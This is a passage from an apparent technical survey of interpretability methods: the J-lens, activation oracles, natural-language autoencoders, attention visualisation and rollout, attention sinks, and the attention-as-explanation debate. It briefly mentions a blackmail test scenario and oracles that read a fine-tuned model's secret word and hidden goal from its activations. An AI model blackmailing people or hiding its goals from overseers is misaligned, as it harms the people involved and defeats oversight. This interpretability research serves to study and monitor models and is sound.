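The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages across texts to remove effects specific to a single text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the direction for "spider" makes "8" more likely. In most other texts it doesn't have this effect, but it may well make the word "spider" more likely. The J-lens therefore shows words that a hidden state tends to make more likely in general, either immediately or later in the text.

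Translating hidden vectors into words can show a calculation in progress. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. A line chart of each number's rank by layer showed the intermediate results, 21 and 42, rising together with 49 until about 71% of the way through the layers. Then 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 came last.

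On six sets of prompts with known intermediate words, the J-lens found those words more reliably than the other two lenses. It was only modestly better than the logit lens on two of the sets, and Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful. Through most of the model, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, as one might expect of a method not designed to do so.

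### How much of a hidden state the words cover

The J-lens gives every token a direction in the residual stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these directions can produce practically any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of all sums of a few token directions, usually at most 25, with positive multipliers. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest such sum, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

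The share of a hidden state's squared length that token directions can account for depends on how many directions are used. For example, if two tokens have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the hidden state is (3, 4), the best approximation using one direction is (0, 4), which accounts for 16 of the 25 units of squared length, or 64%. Using both directions accounts for all 25.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 token directions were typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. By this measure, most of the hidden state lies outside the J-space.

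A small share of the variance could still matter a lot, so the researchers swapped the components of two concepts in the model's hidden vectors and watched the output. If "spider" had the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" had (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn (3, 0.5, 7) into (0.5, 3, 7), leaving the third number unchanged. Real token directions are not at right angles, so the actual arithmetic is longer. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal was named in the prompt or the answer.

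To compare the J-space with the rest of the hidden state, the researchers also built concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts about each concept. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder and swapped one part at a time. In one experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to work out an unstated intermediate step.

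| What the researchers exchanged | Replacement among the top five answers | Answer changed to fit the new intermediate step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors in the first experiment and roughly 10–15% in the second. The first result is less surprising, since the J-lens is built from effects on output words and the sport's name is an output word. The second is stronger evidence because the intermediate word never appears in the output. The second experiment's third row also shows that the remainder has some effect, but this effect almost disappears when the J-space coordinates cannot change. The remainder therefore seems to act mainly by altering the J-space in later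 layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the "global workspace", a theory of how the human brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning. Their measurements do not depend on that comparison, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. They ran the experiments on Anthropic's models but also released code that works on open models.

### Descriptions in sentences

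The J-lens is limited to single tokens, so it can show only fragments of some words. In a test scenario about blackmail it showed only "black", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant with directions for about 12,700 whole words, which found "blackmail". But even a list of whole words, such as "spider, legs, eight", does not show how the words are related.

Patchscopes, a framework from 2024, uses a language model to describe a hidden state in words. A researcher runs the model on one text and copies a hidden state. The researcher then runs the model on a second text, such as a list of names with short descriptions that ends in a placeholder, and replaces the hidden state at the placeholder with the copied one. The model continues the text, ideally with a description of what the copied vector represents, though the wording of the second text also influences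 the continuation.

LatentQA instead trains a language model to take hidden states as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on more varied tasks and tested them in unfamiliar situations. In one example, they fine-tuned a model to play Taboo, helping the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. A second model, the activation oracle, identified both the secret word and the goal of the game from the first model's hidden states. Even narrowly trained oracles often worked in new situations, and each additional type of training data improved the results.

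*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the hidden states and inferring the secret from that text, rather than finding the secret in the hidden states themselves. In Taboo, an oracle that reconstructed a conversation full of hints about leaves and branches might guess "tree" without learning anything about the model's goal. Training rewards this ability, since one of the standard tasks is to predict the words before or after the hidden states. This makes oracles' accuracy scores hard to interpret. A fair test would need a secret that can't be inferred even from the complete text.

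Oracles and similar methods can also produce plausible but false descriptions. Natural-language autoencoders try to limit this risk by training two networks together. The first describes a hidden state in words, and the second learns to rebuild the state from that description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the hidden state, but not that its statements are true, because the second network can learn to use a false phrase that the first always writes in a certain situation.

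A comparison with the J-lens shows how difficult it is to detect such inventions. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator one of the two tools and had it judge 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 represented during six conversations. In four of them, the investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder. In another, where the model replied in Russian to an English message about drinking vodka at night, the investigator scored 6.0 out of 10 with the J-lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder. One claim was that the model already represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka", but the J-lens showed no Russian words that early. Either the J-lens missed something or the autoencoder invented it. The scores can't show which, because the answer key came from earlier autoencoder results.

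The same paper describes a more constrained method, the oracle lens. It proposes short phrases, each with a fixed vector, and a weighted sum of these vectors has to approximate the hidden state. This leaves less room for invention, but the phrases explained only 31% of the variance on average, even after a rescaling that evens out the directions.

### Information without a word

All of these methods assume that the important contents of a hidden state can be put into words. Gurnee and colleagues tested this assumption on the character counts that a model needs to place line breaks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of similar length and set it three tasks. In each task, they also used the J-lens directions to swap any count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties.

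| Task | Two-digit numbers among the top three J-lens words | Effect of the exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the passage | None | The line breaks in the same place |
| State the line's length | At 20 positions | The answer changes from "46" to "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | The answer changes from "F" to "S" |

The pattern was similar across 11 passages. The number appeared in the J-space when the model had to report the count or reason about it, but when the model only had to break the line, it did so without the number appearing there.

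Line breaks may still depend on a count. In the earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing the count stored along a curve in the model's hidden states changed its line breaks. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that a model can store and use a number in a form that the J-lens does not translate.

Removing the ten strongest token directions at every position had similarly uneven effects. When the researchers did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging the sentiment of a text hardly changed. The model can therefore do a good deal of its work without the words that the J-lens shows most strongly. (The researchers spared any direction whose token was about to be output, so this test does not cover the last step of producing a word.)

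Some of the information outside the J-space can still be described in a phrase. For example, feature dictionaries, which split hidden states into many small components, contain a feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation, a concept that no single token names.

The belief states of the small transformer trained on Mess3 are harder to translate, because its predictions depend on the exact position of a point in a triangle. "Probably the third state" would describe thousands of different points. A list of the three probabilities would be precise, but it would not show that the points form a fractal. For information like this, a plot of the right subspace is more useful than words.

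## Drawings of attention weights

Attention weights record which text positions a head reads from. Plots of hidden states and translations into words do not show this, because they describe one position at a time. For a short text, a drawing can show every weight of a head without projection, which avoids the distortions of PCA or UMAP. However, readers tend to infer more from such a drawing than the weights contain.

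### Heatmaps and line drawings

In the worked example with "black cats sleep", the head's weights at "sleep" were 0.09, 0.73 and 0.18. Suppose that "cats" gives 0.40 of its attention to "black" and 0.60 to itself. A heatmap shows the complete matrix, with darker cells for larger weights:

| Attending token | black | cats | sleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| black | █ 1.00 | | |
| cats | ▒ 0.40 | ▓ 0.60 | |
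| sleep | ░ 0.09 | ▓ 0.73 | ░ 0.18 |

Each row adds up to 1. The upper right is empty because tokens in this model cannot attend to later ones.

The line drawing prints the text twice, in two columns. A line runs from each attending token on the left to each token it attends to on the right, and its width represents the weight. If a weight of 1 is 10 pixels wide, the same matrix becomes six lines:

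| Left column | Right column | Width in pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| black | black | 10 |
| cats | black | 4 |
| cats | cats | 6 |
| sleep | black | 0.9 |
| sleep | cats | 7.3 |
| sleep | sleep | 1.8 |

Heatmaps and line drawings show the same attention weights but suit different purposes. A head that always attends to the previous token makes a dark diagonal in a heatmap and a set of parallel sloping lines in a line drawing. A head that always attends to the first token makes a dark vertical stripe in a heatmap and a fan of lines that meet at that token in a line drawing. Line drawings keep the text readable, which helps with a single sentence, but they become cluttered quickly, since a text of 30 tokens has 465 lines.

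### BertViz and exBERT

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes BertViz, an open-source tool that made line drawings of this kind widely available for BERT and GPT-2. The tool builds on a 2017 design by Llion Jones and has three views. The first is the line drawing, in which the user can choose the layer and heads or select a single token to see only its lines. The second shows a thumbnail for every head in the model, which is 24 × 16 = 384 thumbnails per text for the large version of BERT. The third shows the numbers inside a query and a key, and their products, so the user can see which coordinates produce a high score.

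Vig used the third view to examine a GPT-2 head whose attention weights decreased with distance. The queries were nearly identical at every token after the first, so the weights seemed not to depend on the content of the text, and a few coordinates appeared to cause most of the decrease. A heatmap alone would have shown the decrease but not what caused it.

Another example concerned gender bias. GPT-2 continued a text about a doctor and a nurse as though "she" meant the nurse and "he" meant the doctor. Vig found a head in which "she" attended strongly to "nurse", while "he" attended more to "doctor". This suggests that the head may cause the biased continuation, but to show that it does, one would have to change the head and see whether the continuation changes too.

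*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) adds a search of a reference text to the line drawing. When the user selects a token, the tool lists the 50 tokens in that text with the most similar hidden states and shows bar charts of their parts of speech and grammatical roles. The user can also search by the output of one or more heads.

In one test, the researchers hid the word "escape" in a sentence about a girl who ran to a pub "to escape the din of her city". The hidden state at the gap first resembled those of punctuation marks and words like "the". By layer 6 its matches were mostly verbs. A search using the outputs of all the heads found verbs one layer earlier, in layer 5. In 18 of the 50 matches from that search, the token that received the most attention was a verb's direct object. No single head in that layer picked out direct objects, but two heads together did to some extent.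 Someone who examined one drawing at a time would probably miss this pattern. The reference text was a single book, *The Wizard of Oz*, and other texts might have suggested different labels.

Heatmaps remain common in research papers, often next to other measurements. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows heatmaps of attention heads in Google's Gemma 7B and, for one head, a separate plot of the lengths of its value vectors. Some tools collect one head's behaviour over many texts or, like the tool by Yeh and colleagues, draw many texts at once.

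### Combining weights over layers

A heatmap for an upper layer shows attention between hidden states, which by then contain information from many tokens. Suppose "cats" attends only to "black" in layer 1, and "sleep" attends only to "cats" in layer 2. The layer 2 heatmap shows zero attention from "sleep" to "black", although information about "black" can reach "sleep" through "cats".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways of tracing attention back to the input. Both average the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix W. Both also allow for the residual path, by which each position keeps its previous vector:

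A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Here I is the identity matrix, which gives each token a weight of 1 on itself. Attention rollout then multiplies the A matrices of successive layers.

In the example, suppose also that "sleep" attends only to itself in layer 1. After the adjustment, "cats" in layer 1 is half "black" and half "cats", while "sleep" is still all "sleep". In layer 2, "sleep" is half "cats" and half "sleep". Its rollout is therefore

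0.5 × (0.5, 0.5, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5),

with the tokens in the order "black", "cats", "sleep". The word "black" now has a share of 0.25.

Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow between "sleep" and each input token. The route through "cats" to "black" has two pipes of capacity 0.5, so 0.5 can pass. The results for "cats" and for "sleep" itself are also 0.5. These values don't add up to 1 because the calculation for each token can use the full capacity of the shared pipes. Attention flow therefore tends to mark a group of tokens as important, with little difference between their scores.

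The rollout depends heavily on the factor of 0.5, which assumes that a layer's attention output and the vector already in the residual stream contribute equally, whatever their lengths. If the existing vector had a share of 0.9 in both layers, the rollout would be (0.01, 0.09, 0.9), and "black" would fall from 25% to 1%.

Measurements on BERT suggest that equal halves are a poor general description. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, split each hidden state into contributions from the input, the attention parts, the feed-forward parts and constant offsets. Each contribution's share is its dot product with the whole vector, divided by the whole vector's squared length, so the four shares add up to 1. The average attention share was no higher than 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward share was 0.4 or more in most layers. Attention's total influence could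 be greater than its share, because the feed-forward parts partly process what attention has brought in, but rollout leaves out the feed-forward parts.

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the missing verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. To measure a token's importance, they replaced it with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared these changes with the attention from the position used for the prediction. The average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences were:

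| Layer | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow are clearly better than raw weights in the upper layers, but raw weights in the first layer do almost as well as either method in the last layer. On a smaller version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, with importance measured by gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in the input), the final-layer correlations were only 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The good results on verbs may therefore depend on the task or the model.

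In language models that attend only to earlier tokens, every position can attend to the first few tokens, so both methods favour those tokens unless one corrects for the number of positions that could attend to each token. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a competing method, applied rollout to such a model and found large artefacts at the last two patches of an image. On a set of labelled images, its method reached a precision of 65.5, against 43.6 for rollout.

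Researchers still use rollout, especially for images. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer and notes that rollout does not distinguish between possible labels. A rollout map of an image therefore can't show why the model chose one label over another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses terms such as "information flow" only for what the rollout calculation describes, not for what happens to the hidden states.

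### Large weights on short vectors

What a head writes depends on its values as well as its weights. In the worked example, the value of "cats" has length 2 after multiplication by the output matrix. If its length were only 0.1, with the weights unchanged, the contributions at "sleep" would be:

| Token | Weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| black | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
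| cats | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| sleep | 0.18 | 2.24 | 0.40 |

A heatmap would still show "cats" as by far the most important token, although it would now contribute the least.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose drawing the length of each contribution instead of the attention weight. They measure this length after applying the output matrix, so it does not depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the values.

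They applied this to 992 passages from Wikipedia, using the 12-layer version of BERT. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator, a marker that BERT places after each passage, and to full stops and commas. The contributions from these tokens were generally small. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and transformed value length was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to get the shortest vectors from it. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06.

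Common words also had shorter transformed values than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and this length was 0.75, but rarity and attention weight were almost uncorrelated. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of uninformative words mainly through their values, which a heatmap of weights does not show.

A contribution can be long and still have little effect, either because another long contribution in the opposite direction cancels it out or because later layers don't use its direction.

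### Attention sinks

In large language models, the first token often gets the most attention, whatever it is. A token that attracts a large share of attention without having much relevant meaning is called an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 went to the marker at the beginning of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a lower average of 46.7% for a model with 15 billion parameters, with 83% in one of its layers.

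The usual explanation of attention sinks is that softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. The head can then put nearly all its weight on the sink, a token with a very short value vector, and output almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker. In the example text, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

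The first position is a convenient place for a sink because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token also can't attend to any other token, so attention never mixes information from the rest of the text into it.

Barbero and colleagues also explain why idle heads help a model. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and too much mixing over many layers would make the hidden states hard to tell apart. They changed one word from "greatest" to "best" and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change affected the other hidden states much more when they removed the beginning marker. This supports the explanation, although removing a marker that the model normally receives may disturb the model in other ways too.

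Changing softmax provides more direct evidence. Suppose three tokens all have a score of −3. Ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, even though every score is low. Adding 1 to the denominator reduces each weight to 0.05 / 1.15 ≈ 0.04, so the head can stay almost inactive without a sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that this change reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. But such measures don't always remove the sink. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a separate parameter for absorbing unneeded attention.

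Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that the same vertical stripe can come not only from a resting place but also from a head that broadcasts, copying information from one token to all the others. Measuring the sink's value vector and the head's output distinguishes the two cases. The value vector is very short in a resting place. In a broadcasting sink, it has a normal length and the head adds nearly the same vector at every position.

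They found both kinds in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, and tested them by changing the values. Setting a resting place's value to zero had little effect on the final hidden states, but giving it an ordinary value disrupted them. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution also changed the final states. These tests covered only image models, but *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that combine images and text, which also found global information in the sink.

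A sink also makes a heatmap harder to read, because one dark column leaves the other cells pale. Removing that column and rescaling the rest makes weak patterns visible, but it can make an idle head look active. For example, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.50 and 0.50 when the first is removed.

### The dispute over explanation

Many researchers in the 2010s highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reason for a model's prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models tested were recurrent networks, which read the text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top, and none were transformers.

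The researchers first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the output when the word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and the gradient averaged about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler model whose vectors did not mix information between words.

They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights in two ways:

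- In the permutation test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. It was often small, even when one word had originally had a very large weight.
- In the adversarial test, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that were almost completely different.

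In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial ones emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible. They suspect the prediction stays the same because the hidden states mix information across positions. If the vectors at three positions already lead to scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91, changing the weights hardly affects the result. Weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give 0.899, and weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) give 0.906.

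There were exceptions, such as a model that recognised diabetes from hospital notes. A few words in the notes were strong evidence, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the tests with changed weights. A model computes its attention weights with trained parameters, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

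They ran four tests of their own on the classification tasks. In one, they replaced the learned weights with equal weights and retrained the model. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The model hardly needed attention for those texts, so shuffling it there is a poor test of whether attention explains anything when the model does need it. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

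In another test, the same model was trained from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes. This makes the adversarial weights found for those patients less surprising.

In a third test, the researchers trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. They succeeded, but for a comparable change in the output, the attention weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search.

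The last test asked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. A simple network scored each word without seeing its neighbours, and fixed weights determined how much each word counted. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
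| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful, and the alternative ones were much less so. On a fourth task, distinguishing types of anaemia, the two did equally well. Trained attention weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task, which contradicts the view that they are arbitrary.

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm Jain and Wallace's narrower claim that models with quite different attention weights can make nearly the same predictions, and they warn against treating a heatmap as the one faithful account of a decision. They defend it as a plausible account, which is a weaker standard. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concludes that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients or leaving words out. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention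 cannot be an Explanation*, studied cases where attention weights agree with such measures and found that, even then, attention maps were not effective at increasing human participants' trust in a model and reliance on it.

Neither side of the 2019 dispute tested transformers, but the objection about mixed hidden states probably applies more strongly to them, because transformers mix information again in every layer. The weak correlations that Abnar and Zuidema found for raw weights in upper layers are consistent with this. A heatmap still shows exactly which positions a head read from on a given text, and in what proportions.

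### Long texts

The number of attention weights grows roughly with the square of the text length, so a head with 500,500 weights for 1,000 tokens has about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens. At two bytes per weight, storing one head's weights for the longer text takes about 10 gigabytes.

Tracing attention through the layers can take even more computation. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation grows with the square of the text length for rollout and with its fourth power for flow. Going from 20 tokens to 2,000 therefore multiplies the computation by 10,000 for rollout and by 100 million for flow. *AtMan* rejects flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

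Leaving out small weights reduces the number of lines in a drawing. The weights at each position add up to 1, so at most 20 of them can be 0.05 or more. With this threshold, a line drawing for 100,000 tokens has at most 2 million lines, or 0.04% of the original 5 billion. If the first token receives 80% of the attention at every position, at most four other weights per position can reach the threshold, which leaves at most 400,000 lines besides those to the first token. A program can compute one row at a time and discard the small weights immediately, so it never has to store the whole matrix. But if a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each weight is 0.001 and the threshold removes them all.

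Grouping tokens into blocks keeps such heads visible. Dividing 100,000 tokens into blocks of 100 gives 1,000 blocks, and a heatmap of these blocks has 500,500 cells, as many as a token-by-token heatmap for 1,000 tokens. The result depends on how each cell summarises the 10,000 weights between two blocks. If one weight is 0.9 and the rest are zero, their average is 0.00009 and the link disappears. Showing the largest weight preserves the link, but a cell with one strong link then looks the same as a cell with a hundred.

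## Queries and keys in a shared map

A heatmap of attention weights covers one text and does not show what the matching queries and keys have in common. Yeh and colleagues built AttentionViz to study a head over many texts at once. It puts the head's queries and keys into one scatter plot, where every token appears twice, once as a query and once as a key. Ideally, each query lies close to the keys it matches.

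### From 200 sentences to one plot

Yeh and colleagues applied the tool to BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of ViT, with patches of 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 pixels. For each head, they took these steps:

1. Run 200 sentences through the model and record the query and key at every token. This gives about 10,000 vectors of 64 numbers, half of them queries. (For the image models, they used 4 or 10 images.)
2. Add one vector to all the keys so that the keys and the queries have the same average.
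3. Multiply all the queries by a number c and divide all the keys by c.
4. Reduce the vectors to two or three coordinates with t-SNE, UMAP or PCA.
5. Draw the queries in green and the keys in pink.

Without step 2, the queries and keys often form two separate clouds, which makes them hard to compare. The shift does not change the attention weights. If v is the vector added to every key, the dot product with a query q becomes

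q · (k + v) = q · k + q · v

The extra term q · v is the same for every key, so it raises all of this query's scores by the same amount a. Softmax cancels that amount:

e^(s + a) / Σ e^(s + a) = (e^a × e^s) / (e^a × Σ e^s) = e^s / Σ e^s

In the example with "black cats sleep", the query at "sleep" was (1, 2). Adding v = (2, 1) to the keys raises each dot product by 4:

| Token | Key | q · k | Distance to query | Shifted key | New q · k | New distance | Weight in both cases |
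| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| black | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.00 | (3, 1) | 5 | 2.24 | 0.09 |
| cats | (0, 2) | 4 | 1.00 | (2, 3) | 8 | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| sleep | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | (2, 2) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The weights stay the same, but the nearest key changes from "cats" to "sleep". Matching the two averages makes the clouds overlap but does not guarantee that the nearest key gets the most attention.

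Step 3 multiplies the queries by c and the keys by 1/c, which leaves every dot product unchanged. This is part of the general freedom in choosing a head's coordinates. The scaling helps when queries and keys differ greatly in length. If the queries have an average length of 1 and the keys 16, the queries form a small clump inside a loose cloud of keys, and c = 4 brings both averages to 4. Yeh and colleagues chose the c that gave the strongest correlation between distance and dot product, rather than the one that equalised the average lengths. They counted nearby pairs more heavily because those matter most to someone reading the map.

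Scaling alone doesn't change cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), but it moves the average query and the average key, and so changes the shift that aligns them. If the average query is (1, 0) and the average key is (0, 4), the shift is (1, −4). With c = 2, the averages become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the shift becomes (2, −2).

All of the models have 12 layers of 12 heads, so the opening screen shows 144 small plots in a grid, with the early layers at the top. Clicking a plot enlarges it, and clicking a point shows the actual attention weights in that sentence or image. The user can also draw lines on the scatter plot from each token to the two tokens it attends to most. Preparing one set of sentences takes about three hours on a high-end graphics processor.

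### Distance as a stand-in for attention

To check whether nearby queries and keys really match, Yeh and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product for each head. A perfect map would give −1, because the pairs with the highest dot products would be the closest. The averages over heads were:

| Model | Data | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Wikipedia sentences | −0.938 |
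| GPT-2 | Wikipedia sentences | −0.792 |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | Photographs | −0.873 |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | Photographs | −0.884 |

Yeh and colleagues do not state whether they measured these distances before or after the projection. They probably measured them before, since cosine distance makes little sense on a two-dimensional map, where the points (1, 1) and (5, 5) are far apart but have a cosine distance of zero. If so, the correlations do not show that the map is accurate, because t-SNE or UMAP adds its own distortion.

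Strong correlations are also easy to obtain here. If all the queries had the same length and all the keys had the same length, cosine similarity and dot product would rank the pairs identically, and the correlation would be exactly −1 whatever the head did. Even random vectors with 64 independent, normally distributed coordinates give about −0.99. The correlations therefore mainly show how much differences in length change the ranking, and this effect is larger in GPT-2 than in BERT.

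A shared map is also harder to interpret because it combines sentences that the model read separately. With about 5,000 keys from 200 sentences, only about 25 keys belong to the same sentence as a given query. The other 99.5% can't receive attention from that query, however close they are to it. If a query is close to a key from another sentence, this suggests that the head would attend to that key's word if the two words occurred together, but the words' hidden states would then be different, and so would their queries and keys.

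### Spirals, clumps and colours

Several plots for BERT's layer 3 are spirals. Yeh and colleagues coloured one by position in the sentence and found that positions run in order from the outside of the spiral to the inside. The drawing of attention weights confirmed that tokens in this head attend to the next token. Other plots break up into many small clumps. The heads in these plots also attend by position, often more strictly than the heads with spirals.

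To reveal such short steps between tokens, the tool can colour the tokens in a repeating cycle of five, so that the 1st and 6th share a colour. If each token's query sits beside the next token's key, each clump contains queries of one colour and keys of the next colour in the cycle.

In other BERT heads, queries and keys overlap almost completely and form clusters of words with related meanings. Tokens in these heads mostly attend to themselves and to other occurrences of the same word. Searching for a word across the grid helps to distinguish heads that match meanings, where its occurrences tend to form one cluster, from heads that match positions, where they tend to scatter.

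The shapes were much the same for different sets of sentences, with one exception. Some of BERT's later heads produced layered bands for pairs of sentences from a test of whether one follows from the other. These heads attended mostly to the start, middle and end of the text, and queries attended mostly to keys in their own sentence, so the heads may help BERT keep the two sentences apart.

The researchers made images to answer specific questions about ViT. For images with artificial colour and brightness gradients, PCA plots showed that one head arranges colourful patches by hue and another arranges black-and-white patches by brightness. Similar patches grouped together regardless of their position in the images, and the attention weights confirmed that patches attended most to others of the same colour or brightness. For images of wave patterns, a third head arranged the patches by the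 waves' frequency and angle.

Colouring the patches by row and column showed that four heads in layers 1 and 2 attend to the nearest patch on the left, right, top or bottom. In layers 3 and 4, similar heads attend to the whole row or column.

In one of the earliest ViT heads, each patch's query and key nearly overlapped on the map, and each patch attended only to itself. This suggested that the head's query and key matrices were similar. If they were identical, each token's query would equal its key, which tends to give the token a high score with itself. The researchers compared the weights directly, without any projection, and found a correlation of 0.94 between the two matrices.

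### Long keys in GPT-2

In many GPT-2 heads, queries and keys have very different lengths. The average query length minus the average key length is −4.59 in GPT-2, compared with 0.41 in BERT. None of the experts Yeh and colleagues consulted could explain the difference.

The gap does not itself affect attention, and step 3 can close it, but it could still reveal something about training. Yeh and colleagues point to a later paper on vision transformers that traced serious training instability to queries and keys of uncontrolled length.

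### What the experts thought

Yeh and colleagues interviewed five machine-learning researchers before designing the tool. After building it, they showed it to two of those researchers and two new experts. Several found the grid of all heads the most novel and valuable part. One worried that so many heads and features might be overwhelming. Three immediately noticed the spirals and other shapes and wondered how much of the structure came from position alone. The experts suggested altering or removing the model's position vectors to find out.

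Another expert liked the patterns but doubted the projections behind them and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The interviews cannot resolve this doubt because they collected opinions and did not test whether people using the tool reach correct conclusions about a model.

AttentionViz also leaves out the value vectors. A map can therefore suggest why a head attends to a token, but not what the head copies from it. Yeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to show values together with queries and keys.

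### Comparing matching and non-matching pairs

A cluster of queries and keys shows that they match, but not which directions in the 64-dimensional space produce the match. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for those directions. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of the AttentionViz team also worked on the method.

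The user first chooses a property, such as "belongs to the category that the question asks about". The next step is to collect queries with two kinds of key: keys that match the query in this property and keys that don't. Everything else should be the same on average. With q and k as columns of numbers, q kᵀ is a table of every number in q multiplied by every number in k. The method compares the average tables:

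ΔC = (average of q kᵀ over matching pairs) − (average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs)

Suppose a head has two dimensions, of which the first stores the category and the second stores something irrelevant. Fruit has a 1 in the first place of its key and an animal has −1. Two queries ask for fruit:

| Query | Matching key | Non-matching key | First row of the difference | Second row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
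| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 4, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Average | | | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

Averaging cancels out the irrelevant dimension and leaves 4, the average amount by which matching raises the dot product. The dot product rises from −1 to 3 for one query and from −3 to 1 for the other.

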